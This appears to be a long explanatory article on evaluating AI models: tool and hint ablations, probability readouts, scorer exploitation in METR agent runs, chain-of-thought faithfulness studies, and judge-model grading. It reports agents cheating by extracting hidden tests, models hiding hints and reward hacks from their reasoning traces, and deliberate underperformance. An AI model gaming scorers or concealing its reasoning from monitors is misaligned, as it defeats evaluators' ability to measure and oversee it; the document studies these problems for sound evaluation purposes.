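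| Supply a tool | The model can do the parts that the tool doesn't do | The difficulty lies outside what the tool does |
| Remove a tool | The model didn't need the tool | The tool may have been doing the work under test |
| Name the method | The model can use the method but didn't choose it | The model can't carry out the method reliably |
| Forbid the alternative | The model had a choice of methods | The model depended on the alternative, or became too cautious to answer |
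| Sample many times | The model can sometimes solve the problem, if guessing can't explain the successes | The chance of success per attempt is very low |
| Read token probabilities | The model has information that its answers don't express | The probabilities contain no sign of that information |
| Vary the problem | The method generalizes | Earlier successes may have come from memory or coincidence |

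Most of these results still have more than one possible explanation. For instance, when Ren and colleagues forbade shortcuts, some models gave up on problems they could apparently have solved properly.

The results also depend on the limits the evaluator sets. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a capability as the set of targets a system can reach within given limits on its work and input. Under this definition, a model can have a capability with 50,000 tokens of reasoning and lack it with 500. The paper counts a change to the input as assistance if it reduces the work needed or improves performance within the same budget. Naming the method usually counts as assistance. A model that succeeds after being told the method can apply it, but might never have found it on its own.

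Evaluators can also supply the result of an earlier step. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) does this for models that handle both images and text. To say which of two bars in a chart is taller, for example, a model first has to read their heights. The paper defines the model's capability on a task X as

Cap(X; a) = P(X is correct | the evaluator sets the prerequisites to a)

The evaluator measures the model's accuracy with no prerequisite facts supplied, with correct ones, and with false ones. Suppose a model picks the taller bar in a chart 60% of the time unaided and 98% of the time when given the correct heights. Most of its mistakes then come from misreading the chart. If the correct heights raised its accuracy only to 63%, misreading would explain few of its mistakes. If false heights lowered its accuracy below 60%, the model would be relying on the supplied heights over the chart.

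Repeated sampling needs a threshold for the success rate, because random guessing will eventually produce a correct answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls a problem feasible for a model only if the model's chance of solving it is above zero by some margin, δ. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, while a random guesser on a problem with 1,000 possible answers has only a 9.5% chance. The margin has to suit the question format, because random guessing succeeds 25% of the time on a four-option question and a 5% margin would not rule it out.

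### Right answers hidden in the scores

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an evaluator with access to these probabilities can read them instead of asking the model a question. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares the two approaches. An evaluator can check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

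Hu and Levy tested six models from 2022 and earlier. Reading a model's probabilities directly generally worked as well as prompting it, or better. The two measures agreed less as the prompt moved further from next-word prediction. They concluded that a failed prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge. The gap may be larger or smaller in current models, and the test can't be run on many of them. Two days before the paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its models.

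Answer probabilities can also mislead. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave models logic problems with three possible answers, "true", "false" and "unknown". They took the answer with the highest log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it) as the model's choice. On one set of 1,000 problems, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" 999 times and got 33.3% right, the same as chance.

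To find out whether the scores still contained useful information, the researchers added a fixed amount to the score of each answer. They used the same amounts for every problem, and chose them so that the three answers would come up about equally often on a separate set of problems. They didn't need to know the correct answers to that set. Here is one problem for which the correct answer is "true":

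| | "True" | "False" | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the correction | −5.89 | −6.18 | **−3.49** |
| Amount added | 3.25 | 1.55 | 0 |
| Score after the correction | **−2.64** | −4.63 | −3.49 |

With this correction, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 33.3% to 60.2%. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, it rose from 33.4% to 67.8%. Using 25 problems to set the adjustments worked almost as well as using 1,000.

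The correction has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't teach a model logic. When the researchers shuffled the corrected answers among the problems, keeping the same number of each, the shuffled answers did far worse, so the gain doesn't come just from spreading the answers more evenly. The gain also held on problems that a simple word-matching program got wrong, so the model wasn't relying only on the crudest verbal clues.

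Yan and colleagues' results show that a score at chance level can hide real information about the answers, but their claim to "definitively show" that many apparent failures mask intact internal logic is too strong. A solver who knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 60%. The smallest Qwen model improved only from 33.3% to 38.1%, and two Pythia models showed no reliable gain. The method also assumes that the evaluator knows how common each answer is, and all the test sets had equal numbers of each. The researchers suspect that the problem would shrink if models could write out their reasoning, but they did not test this.

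### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

A dispute about analogies shows how several of these tests work together. Millière and Rathkopf discuss it as an example of an auxiliary task demand. In 2023, Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average human performance on several kinds of new analogy problems. In one kind, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way, moving the last letter forward two places to get MNQ.

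In 2024, Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the alphabet used in the problem, and the models did worse. Suppose the new alphabet begins H Q D V M B T K S R. If HQD becomes HQM, then BTK should become BTR, because R is two places after K, just as M is two places after D. The rule is the same, but the familiar order of the letters no longer helps. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

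Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires solvers to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models did poorly without a tool. They reported that GPT-4 could solve the new problems when it could write and run code. The code did the counting, but the model still had to work out that the last letter moves two places and apply that rule to a new string, so the result is good evidence that the model could find the analogy.

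Lewis and Mitchell's result is still relevant. People also have to track positions in the scrambled alphabet, and they manage it without a computer. Anyone who used one of these models without tools could not have relied on it for analogies in unfamiliar material.

Evaluators can test the counting explanation more directly by asking models, without any analogy, which letter comes two places after K in the scrambled alphabet. If counting is the obstacle, models should often get this wrong too, and they should do better on analogies that need no counting, such as deleting a repeated letter. If a model counts correctly but still fails the analogies, its failures need a different explanation.

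### Agents that exploit the scorer

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a program that runs its code. One method it can choose is to attack the test itself. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that the ability to run code gives agents many new, unintended ways to solve evaluation tasks.

*From Grind to Grasp* distinguishes between sound and complete tests. A test is sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. A scorer that an agent can trick is unsound and gives models too much credit. A scorer that rejects a correct answer because of its format is incomplete and gives them too little.

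METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, faces this problem when it estimates a model's time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's procedure. The model attempts each task six times. Software and staff flag runs that may have exploited the scorer, and several reviewers decide how to score them. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, because too few could explain a failure.

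In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task disallows. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

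The estimated time horizon depended mainly on what METR did with those runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Its tasks also give unreliable results above 16 hours. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

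The success rate depends on how the evaluator counts attempts in which the model cheated. Suppose that in six attempts at a task, a model succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once, and gets a passing score by cheating three times. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives 2 of 6 (33%), which is how often the model did the task as intended. Counting them as successes gives 5 of 6 (83%), which is how often it got a passing score. Excluding them gives 2 of 3 (67%), which is how often it succeeded when it made an honest attempt.

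Discarding the cheating runs follows Harding and Sharadin's procedure, and their warning about narrow evidence applies because METR was left with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The confidence interval is therefore very wide. The estimate may also be too high if the model mostly cheated when it was stuck, because METR would then have discarded attempts that would otherwise have failed. Counting cheating as failure may instead make the estimate too low, since the model may have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating.

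### Ability and inclination

How often a model cheats can depend on a single sentence in the prompt. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, a participant asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up the training of a model, and o3 exploited the scorer in all ten runs. Clearer instructions about what was allowed didn't help. But when the participant added a warning that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 cheated in only three of ten runs. The sample is small and a judge model classified the runs, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

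The added sentence changed what o3 was inclined to do and gave it no new information about how to do the task. A score that counts only legitimate successes combines inclination with ability:

share of legitimate successes = share of honest attempts × success rate on those attempts

Two very different models can therefore get the same score.

| | Honest attempts | Success rate on those attempts | Legitimate successes |
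|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Model B | 90% | 40% | 36% |

If a better prompt made both models attempt every task honestly, Model A might rise to 90% and Model B only to 40%. Model A's gain would be smaller if it had been avoiding the harder tasks. No single number can show both how often a model chooses a legitimate method and how well it does with one.

Someone who plans to use a model with ordinary prompts needs the results in the last column, while someone checking whether the model could do something dangerous needs its success rate under the most favorable conditions. An evaluator can report both and include the prompt, since the wording of instructions may affect how often models cheat, according to METR.

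A model might also fail on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and also detected many cases of cheating. Such a review works only if a model that underperforms on purpose leaves some sign of it in its reasoning trace.

### When an excuse is good enough

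Someone defending a model could explain away any failure by pointing to one of the many auxiliary factors. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) treats the conclusion that a model lacks an ability as an inference to the best explanation. A failure supports that conclusion only if no other explanation is at least as good.

Grzankowski and colleagues use the example of counting the letter r in "strawberry", which language models have often got wrong. A model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a problem of perception, and they think the mistake is weak evidence about the model's cognitive abilities.

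That explanation is plausible, but it holds only if the model succeeds once the factor is removed. If tokens are the problem, the model should count correctly when the letters are separated, as in "s t r a w b e r r y". If it still gets the number wrong, tokens don't explain the error, and a missing ability becomes more likely.

The change that removes the factor must not also do the task for the model. If the prompt says that r is the third, eighth and ninth letter of "strawberry", a correct answer shows only that the model can count three positions. One safeguard is to make the same change for a weaker model known to lack the ability. If that model also succeeds, the new version is probably too easy. There is some evidence that Yan and colleagues' correction does not do the task for the model, because the Pythia models still failed with it.

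Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at the Tower of Hanoi when it had to give only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer does not explain the failure. Occasional errors are a better explanation, because checking each move let a small model solve a very large puzzle.

Some excuses make no prediction. For example, a defender can always claim, without naming a prompt, that a better one would have worked. Evaluators can't completely rule this out because they can't try every prompt. But each serious attempt that fails makes the excuse less credible, and the defender can support the claim by producing a prompt that works.

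## Does the written solution show how the model reached its answer?

An evaluator who only needs a correct proof can grade the text alone, even if the model guessed the result and filled in the argument afterwards. Someone who wants to predict how the model will do on new problems has to know whether it used the method it wrote down.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

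That explanation describes a correct way to add, but it is a poor basis for predicting how the model will do on longer numbers. Column addition works for numbers of any length, whereas a last digit and a rough estimate determine the sum only if the estimate is off by less than 5, which is much harder to achieve with six-digit numbers.

The model gave its explanation after it had answered, so the finding doesn't show that a trace written before the answer is equally misleading. A trace that comes first can affect the answer, and researchers have tested whether it does by planting hints, cutting traces short and changing their contents. These tests go further than checking whether the text and the answer agree. In ConceptARC, the rules and grids mostly did agree.

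### Hints that the trace leaves out

In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint added. One hint was that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A. Another was a message saying the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, followed by the answer. Some hints were deliberately wrong. The researchers confirmed that the models were using the hints, then checked how often the traces mentioned them.

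Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more troubling hints, such as the one about unauthorized access, Claude did so 41% of the time and R1 19%. The traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When the hint was right, a model could take its answer from the hint, give a plausible argument for it, and be marked correct without the written solution showing where the answer came from.

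The rate depends on which hints researchers use and how they score the traces. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* used similar hints and found that R1 described their influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Anthropic also tested whether rewarding Claude for correct answers to difficult mathematics and coding problems would make its traces more faithful. At first, the rate of mentioning hints rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The rates then leveled off at 28% and 20%, respectively, even with much more training.

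In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often wrote an argument for the wrong answer instead.

These results come from tests of early-2025 models on questions they could answer without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic suggests that when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, a model may be unable to leave out its real reasoning.

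### Causal importance and sufficiency

A hint experiment can detect only the influence researchers planted. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposed two measures that apply to any trace.

Causal importance of reasoning (CIR) shows how much the answer changes when the trace is cut short. The researchers keep only the first k tokens of a trace that is T tokens long and make the model answer at once. They record pₖ, the probability that the model now gives to the answer it reached with the full trace, and compare it with p_T, the probability after the full trace:

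CIR = [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)] / T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two probabilities p and q, it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 if p and q are equal and 1 if one of them is 0 and the other is 1. Here are three imaginary traces, each only four tokens long.

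| When the model settles on its answer | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first cut | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Between the second and third tokens | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 0.27 |
| At the last token | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 0.40 |

Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR near 0 as a sign that the model had effectively chosen its answer before it started writing. But a model could also work out the answer in the first tenth of the trace and spend the rest checking it. Its CIR could be 0.1 or lower even though its answer depended on what it wrote.

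Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) shows whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to a second model, the verifier, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the verifier gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise

In the theater problem, the theater sells three-quarters of its 168 seats at $5 each. A reader can get $630 from the trace "12 × 14 = 168, 168 × 3/4 = 126, 126 × 5" without seeing the question, so its SR is 1. If the trace is instead "find the number of seats, take the share sold and multiply by the price", the reader needs the question to get any number, so its SR is 0.

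Yu and colleagues describe SR as permissive because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. A false step can also pass if it misleads the verifier both times.

A clear derivation that a model writes after settling on its answer has a high SR but a low CIR, while vague notes that the model depends on have the reverse. Even high scores on both measures don't guarantee faithfulness, because the answer can depend on the text and also on something the text doesn't mention, such as a hint.

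### Answer-only rewards on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues used both measures to study how traces change when training rewards only right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that programs can grade. CIR fell on 19 of the tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. SR fell on 17. The results show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better traces, but they don't show that this training usually makes traces worse, since neither measure fell on a majority of tasks.

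The effect of training depended on the task. On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations of lines and the point where the lines met, and both measures rose. On puzzles that require a series of operations on a grid of numbers, accuracy improved, but the traces shrank to general plans that left out the intermediate grids. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

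To find out whether the model needed its traces, the researchers trained it again to answer without them. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained without traces was about 5 points more accurate on average. On tasks where at least one measure was high, the model trained with traces was 18 points more accurate. The first result supports the researchers' interpretation of a low CIR, because the model should have done worse without a trace if it had been doing essential work early in the trace.

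The study used only small models. The main results come from a model with 3 billion parameters, and the others had between 1.5 and 7 billion. None had learned to write long reasoning traces before the experiment. The researchers also chose tasks that the main model could already partly solve, so harder tasks might give different results.

### Making the answer depend on the trace

Yu and colleagues found two ways to raise both measures. For the first, they took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended close to 0 and asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to write out the reasoning as if teaching a student. Before the reward training, they trained the small model to imitate these traces without showing it the final answers.

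| Example traces | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 64 | About 0.4 | About 0.65 |
| 512 | About 0.4 | About 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% with no examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. The model could apparently learn a written method for these tasks but had not learned one from rewards alone.

The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the measures to the reward:

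reward = answer score + α × SR, or answer score + β × CIR

Weights of 1 worked best. Both measures rose even though the researchers rewarded only one at a time, and accuracy stayed about the same as with answer-only rewards.

A model could raise its SR just by copying the question into the trace, so the researchers removed paraphrases of the question and scored the traces again. SR had still improved. CIR may have a similar weakness, because a model that did not commit to an answer until its last few tokens would score higher even if it did not use the intermediate steps.

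### Right answers after invalid traces

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found that models took unacknowledged shortcuts in their solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found that n = 2 didn't work, then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards, without testing any larger n. Its final answer was correct. When the researchers asked the same model in a new chat whether the step was an obviously invalid deduction, it answered yes.

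A careful grader would see the gap in this solution and reject it without knowing anything about the model's computation. But the text doesn't show how the model reached the answer. The model could have memorized it, guessed it, or computed it in a way that it didn't write down.

Such cases are hard to count when solutions are written in natural language. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find routes through 30-by-30 grids. Each training example included a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it considered and the estimated cost of each. The program checked whether the traces the models wrote were correct runs of A*.

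Although every trace in the training data was correct, the models produced some correct answers with invalid traces. On mazes of the type it had trained on, one model wrote a valid trace for 97.7% of its correct answers. Another model, trained on mazes with loops, did so for 81.1%. In a separate test of longer searches, the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 87.9% on searches of familiar length to 51.8% on the longest searches.

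The researchers then rewarded the models only for correct routes. The model trained on mazes with loops went from 56.2% to 89.1% accuracy, but the share of its correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Correct answers with valid traces therefore fell from 46% to 39% of all mazes. The other model's traces stayed almost entirely valid. Using CoT-Pass@K, Wen and colleagues found that reasoning improved under the same kind of reward in a much larger model on competition problems, so the effect isn't the same everywhere.

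Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on traces that belonged to different mazes. This table shows the results for mazes without loops.

| Traces in the training data | Correct routes | Correct routes with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | Not applicable |
| Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| From other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

Training on traces helped a great deal, but whether the traces described the right maze mattered little. A trace can therefore be useful to a model for reasons unrelated to its apparent meaning.

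That finding holds only partly for arithmetic. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models of 124 million parameters on iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems that records which quantities each answer depends on. The training problems needed up to 15 operations. A model trained on traces from other problems still got 82% of problems in that range right, but most of these were short. With 20 or more operations, it got about 17% right, hardly better than the 15% that always answering 0 would have scored. A model trained on correct traces still got 58% right at 23 operations.

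On these hardest problems, 31.6% of that model's correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces had no mistakes in form or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities.

The check is stricter than most teachers. One problem states that each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in each salt marsh, which is 21. A step that needs the number of glands still fails if it uses the number of manatees. A human grader might accept some of the traces behind the 31.6%.

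Puduppully and colleagues point out that a model that writes an invalid trace may still have done useful reasoning internally. They measured whether traces were valid derivations, not whether they were faithful to the model's internal reasoning.

### Changing a step and watching the answer

If a model uses its trace, changing the trace should sometimes change the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, corrupted one step of the trace, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In the theater problem, this might mean changing "12 × 14 = 168" to "12 × 14 = 148". A model that then answers $555 has used the written number, while one that still answers $630 has either ignored or corrected it.

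| Problems | Model's normal accuracy | Corrupted traces that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Differences in the kind of corruption used on each set don't explain the trend. When Jia and Mu made numerical changes to multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, 64.5% of the traces led to a wrong answer, 16 times the rate on GSM8K. They conclude that a trace has little effect on the answer when a task is easy for the model, but begins to determine the answer as tasks get harder.

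Some of these changes worked more like Anthropic's hints. On the multiple-choice questions, one kind of corruption was a confident statement that a wrong option was correct. A model that is unsure of a fact may follow such a statement even if it doesn't need a trace to answer. On MMLU's questions about global facts, which usually take little reasoning, 53.7% of the corrupted traces led to a wrong answer. The arithmetic results are better evidence that the model needed the trace to answer.

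Models trained to write long traces recover more easily. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the traces of nine such models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on problems that all of them could solve. They inserted false facts, random characters or unrelated text from Wikipedia, or paraphrased the reasoning. The models usually still reached the right answer in most of their eight attempts, though early changes did more harm than late ones.

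Even when the models recovered, the inserted text affected what they wrote. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of a trace, and the models often wrote "wait" or "let me check" before recovering. Paraphrasing the reasoning removed many of these expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell even though the content was the same.

Models can't do some tasks reliably without writing out intermediate steps. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, models without a trace soon lost track of a running total, while reasoning models kept track for much longer. The written totals probably carry the calculation from one step to the next. This is worth testing directly because, as the maze results show, a model can benefit from text without using its apparent meaning. An evaluator can change one total in the trace and check whether the final answer changes by the same amount.

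### Training that made shortcuts harder to see

Training can also weaken the connection between what a model writes and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google looked at how often the model mentioned its reward hacks, ways to score highly without doing the task as intended, in its reasoning traces.

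In a small training run that was not part of any production model, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces, but features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the trace didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model produced 100 hacks at the start and their number grew by 26%, in line with those features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
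|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

The number of hidden hacks would have quadrupled. An evaluator who searched the traces for hacking terms would have reported a large improvement while the behavior got worse. In a comparable run, after Google had removed visibility of the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the written reasoning caused the change.

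The same problem could affect anyone who trains a model on scores of its solution paths. Suppose a developer uses a panel of judges like Ren and colleagues' to penalize answers found by numerical search. The model might learn to derive its answers, or it might keep searching and learn to write up the results as derivations. Derivation-adjusted accuracy would rise in either case.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that training on the trace can still be useful, at least for small models. A developer who trains this way needs a test that isn't part of the reward and doesn't rely on the trace. For the model penalized for searching, the test could be a set of new problems with too many possibilities to search. A model that learned to derive its answers should do better on these problems than it did before training, while one that only learned to hide its searches should not.

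## Who can grade a solution path reliably?

Experts, judge models and formal proof checkers can all grade a solution path, but they have different weaknesses. Experts often disagree about where an argument goes wrong. Judge models tend to accept a flawed argument if its conclusion is right. A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but it works only on proofs written in a special programming language, and it can't check whether they prove what their author intended.

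### How well experts agree

Yeadon and colleagues began their study of physics solutions with a pilot in which six annotators independently read the same 18 solutions. On average, two annotators agreed:

- 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct
- 86% of the time on whether the solution contained an error
- 43% of the time on the exact step of the first error (64% if neighboring steps count as a match)

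If annotators make mistakes independently and equally often on sound and flawed solutions, 86% agreement means each is wrong about 8% of the time. Experts can therefore tell sound solutions from flawed ones fairly well, but one expert's choice of step is weak evidence of where the first error is.

For the main study, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which gave 237 solutions. Physicists labeled 174 of them. Separately, two models labeled all 237 by debating each solution over several rounds. On the 174 solutions labeled by both, the physicists and the models agreed 79% of the time on whether there was an error. When both named a step, they named the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% for random choices. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. In the final labels, 130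 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but at least one false step.

### What judge models gain from seeing the answer

Eight judge models, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, looked for the first false step in each solution. The researchers varied how much the judges saw. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of clean solutions that it passes. A judge that flags everything, or flags at random, scores 0.5.

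| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions with the exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, with later steps hidden | 0.614 | 20% |
| The whole solution | 0.637 | 26% |
| The solution and a reference answer labeled unverified | 0.712 | 29% |
| The solution and a reference answer labeled correct | 0.796 | 38% |
| The solution first, then the correct answer and a chance to revise | 0.783 | 42% |

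Judges seem to check reasoning much better when they are given the correct answer, but the gain looks different when the three kinds of solution are separated. The first row of the next table is approximate because it combines the published averages.

| Kind of solution | Flagged without the answer | Flagged with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | About 65% | About 95% |
| Right answer, but a false step | 52% | 44% |
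| Right answer, no error | 35% | 24% |

When given the answer, the judges caught nearly all the solutions with wrong final answers and wrongly flagged fewer error-free ones. They did not get better at finding errors in solutions with right answers. Their detection rate for these fell from 52% to 44%, though this could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3.

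A program that only compares final answers would show the same pattern in an extreme form. It would flag all 83 wrong answers and nothing else, so it would catch 78% of the 107 flawed solutions and pass every clean one. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, higher than that of any judge working without the answer. But it would miss all 24 flawed solutions with right answers, and it could not identify which step was false in any solution.

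### The same reasoning with a different certificate

Solutions with wrong answers may also contain more obvious errors, so comparing them with the other 24 can't prove that the judges relied on the conclusion. Yeadon and colleagues therefore kept each solution fixed and changed only the "certificate", the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. They ran this test on seven of the eight judges.

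In the first test, the researchers took 82 solutions with wrong answers and certified each wrong answer as correct. The share that the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true certificate and 39 points lower than with no certificate. A judge that checked the steps independently would have given the same verdict each time, because the steps had not changed.

The false certificate even led judges to pass solutions in which they had already found an error. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact first false step without seeing any answer. The judges passed 98 of those solutions when given the false answer, but only 2 when given the true one.

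The second test used 50 clean solutions. This time the researchers certified another model's wrong answer to the same question, and the flagging rate rose by 58 points. Of the 199 new flags, 165 were for a step in the middle of the solution rather than its conclusion. The judges were reporting errors in steps that experts had labeled sound.

The false certificate also misled stronger judges. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions without a certificate and 19% with the false one. The researchers point out that this isn't necessarily irrational, because a judge that treats the certificate as correct has good reason to suspect any solution that contradicts it. The judges still checked the steps to some extent, since they didn't pass every solution that matched the false certificate. But a score from judges who can see the answer reflects both the argument and the conclusion,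 and errors in real answer keys can mislead judges in the same way.

### What the 24 cases can support

The finding about errors behind right answers rests on only 24 solutions, and the lead author settled the label for 16 of them. The human and model labelers could also see the reference answer, so they may have missed subtle errors in solutions that matched it. The certificate tests are less vulnerable to these problems. The first test depends mainly on whether the final answer was wrong, which the two sets of labels agreed on 96% of the time.

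Most of the 24 errors were also minor. Eight were in passages that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors that did not affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. For one of them, part of the question was whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency goes down, but its argument was about amplitude.

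16% of the right answers came with a false step, but only 1.3% were right by luck. An evaluator who wants to find lucky answers needs a grader who can tell whether the answer depends on the error, which is harder than judging whether a step is false.

### Judges that solve the problem themselves

Hiding the answer key doesn't help much if the judge can work out the answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested this with 1,001 flawed solutions to school and competition mathematics problems, all ending in the right answer. They call the set VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning". It has four kinds of flaw:

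- The problem leaves out a fact, and the solution uses the fact anyway.
- The steps are in a random order.
- An essential step is missing.
- The argument is circular.

In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. A circular solution gives the number of trucks as 20 by the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", because 20 is the number that meets the conditions. GPT-6 Astra gave this solution full marks. According to a summary of its reasoning, it credited the student with a valid equation that the student never wrote.

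The models graded solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

| Grader | Flawed solutions with right answers that it marked down |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| People | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% |
| o1 | 25.2% |

Each of the nine models in the study solved at least 94.7% of the problems and marked down at least 97.4% of solutions with both wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. The 195 people solved 80.8% of their problems, so they were only slightly worse at grading than at solving.

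The comparison with people puts the models at somewhat of a disadvantage, because people saw only grade-school problems, while about half of the models' set came from competition mathematics, where the models graded less accurately. Some of the flaws are also debatable. In one solution, Henry's bike trip is 60 miles, 40 miles remain after his first stop, and he rides 25 miles between stops. The solution omits the step of subtracting the 15 miles from his second stop to the end. The grading instructions penalize such gaps, but many teachers would accept this one, and people were close to chance on the solutions with missing steps. Yeadon and colleagues' rule wouldn't count an omission like this as an error.

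VAIR is still a useful benchmark for judges, because a judge can't do well on it by checking answers. The best judge, Claude Fable 5, scored 83.4%, which means it gave full marks to about one flawed solution in six. VAIR doesn't test whether a judge can find the faulty step. The best evidence on that comes from the physics study, where judges that weren't given the answer found the exact step only 26% of the time. On the 19 solutions where all the labels agreed on the step, they found it 38% of the time.

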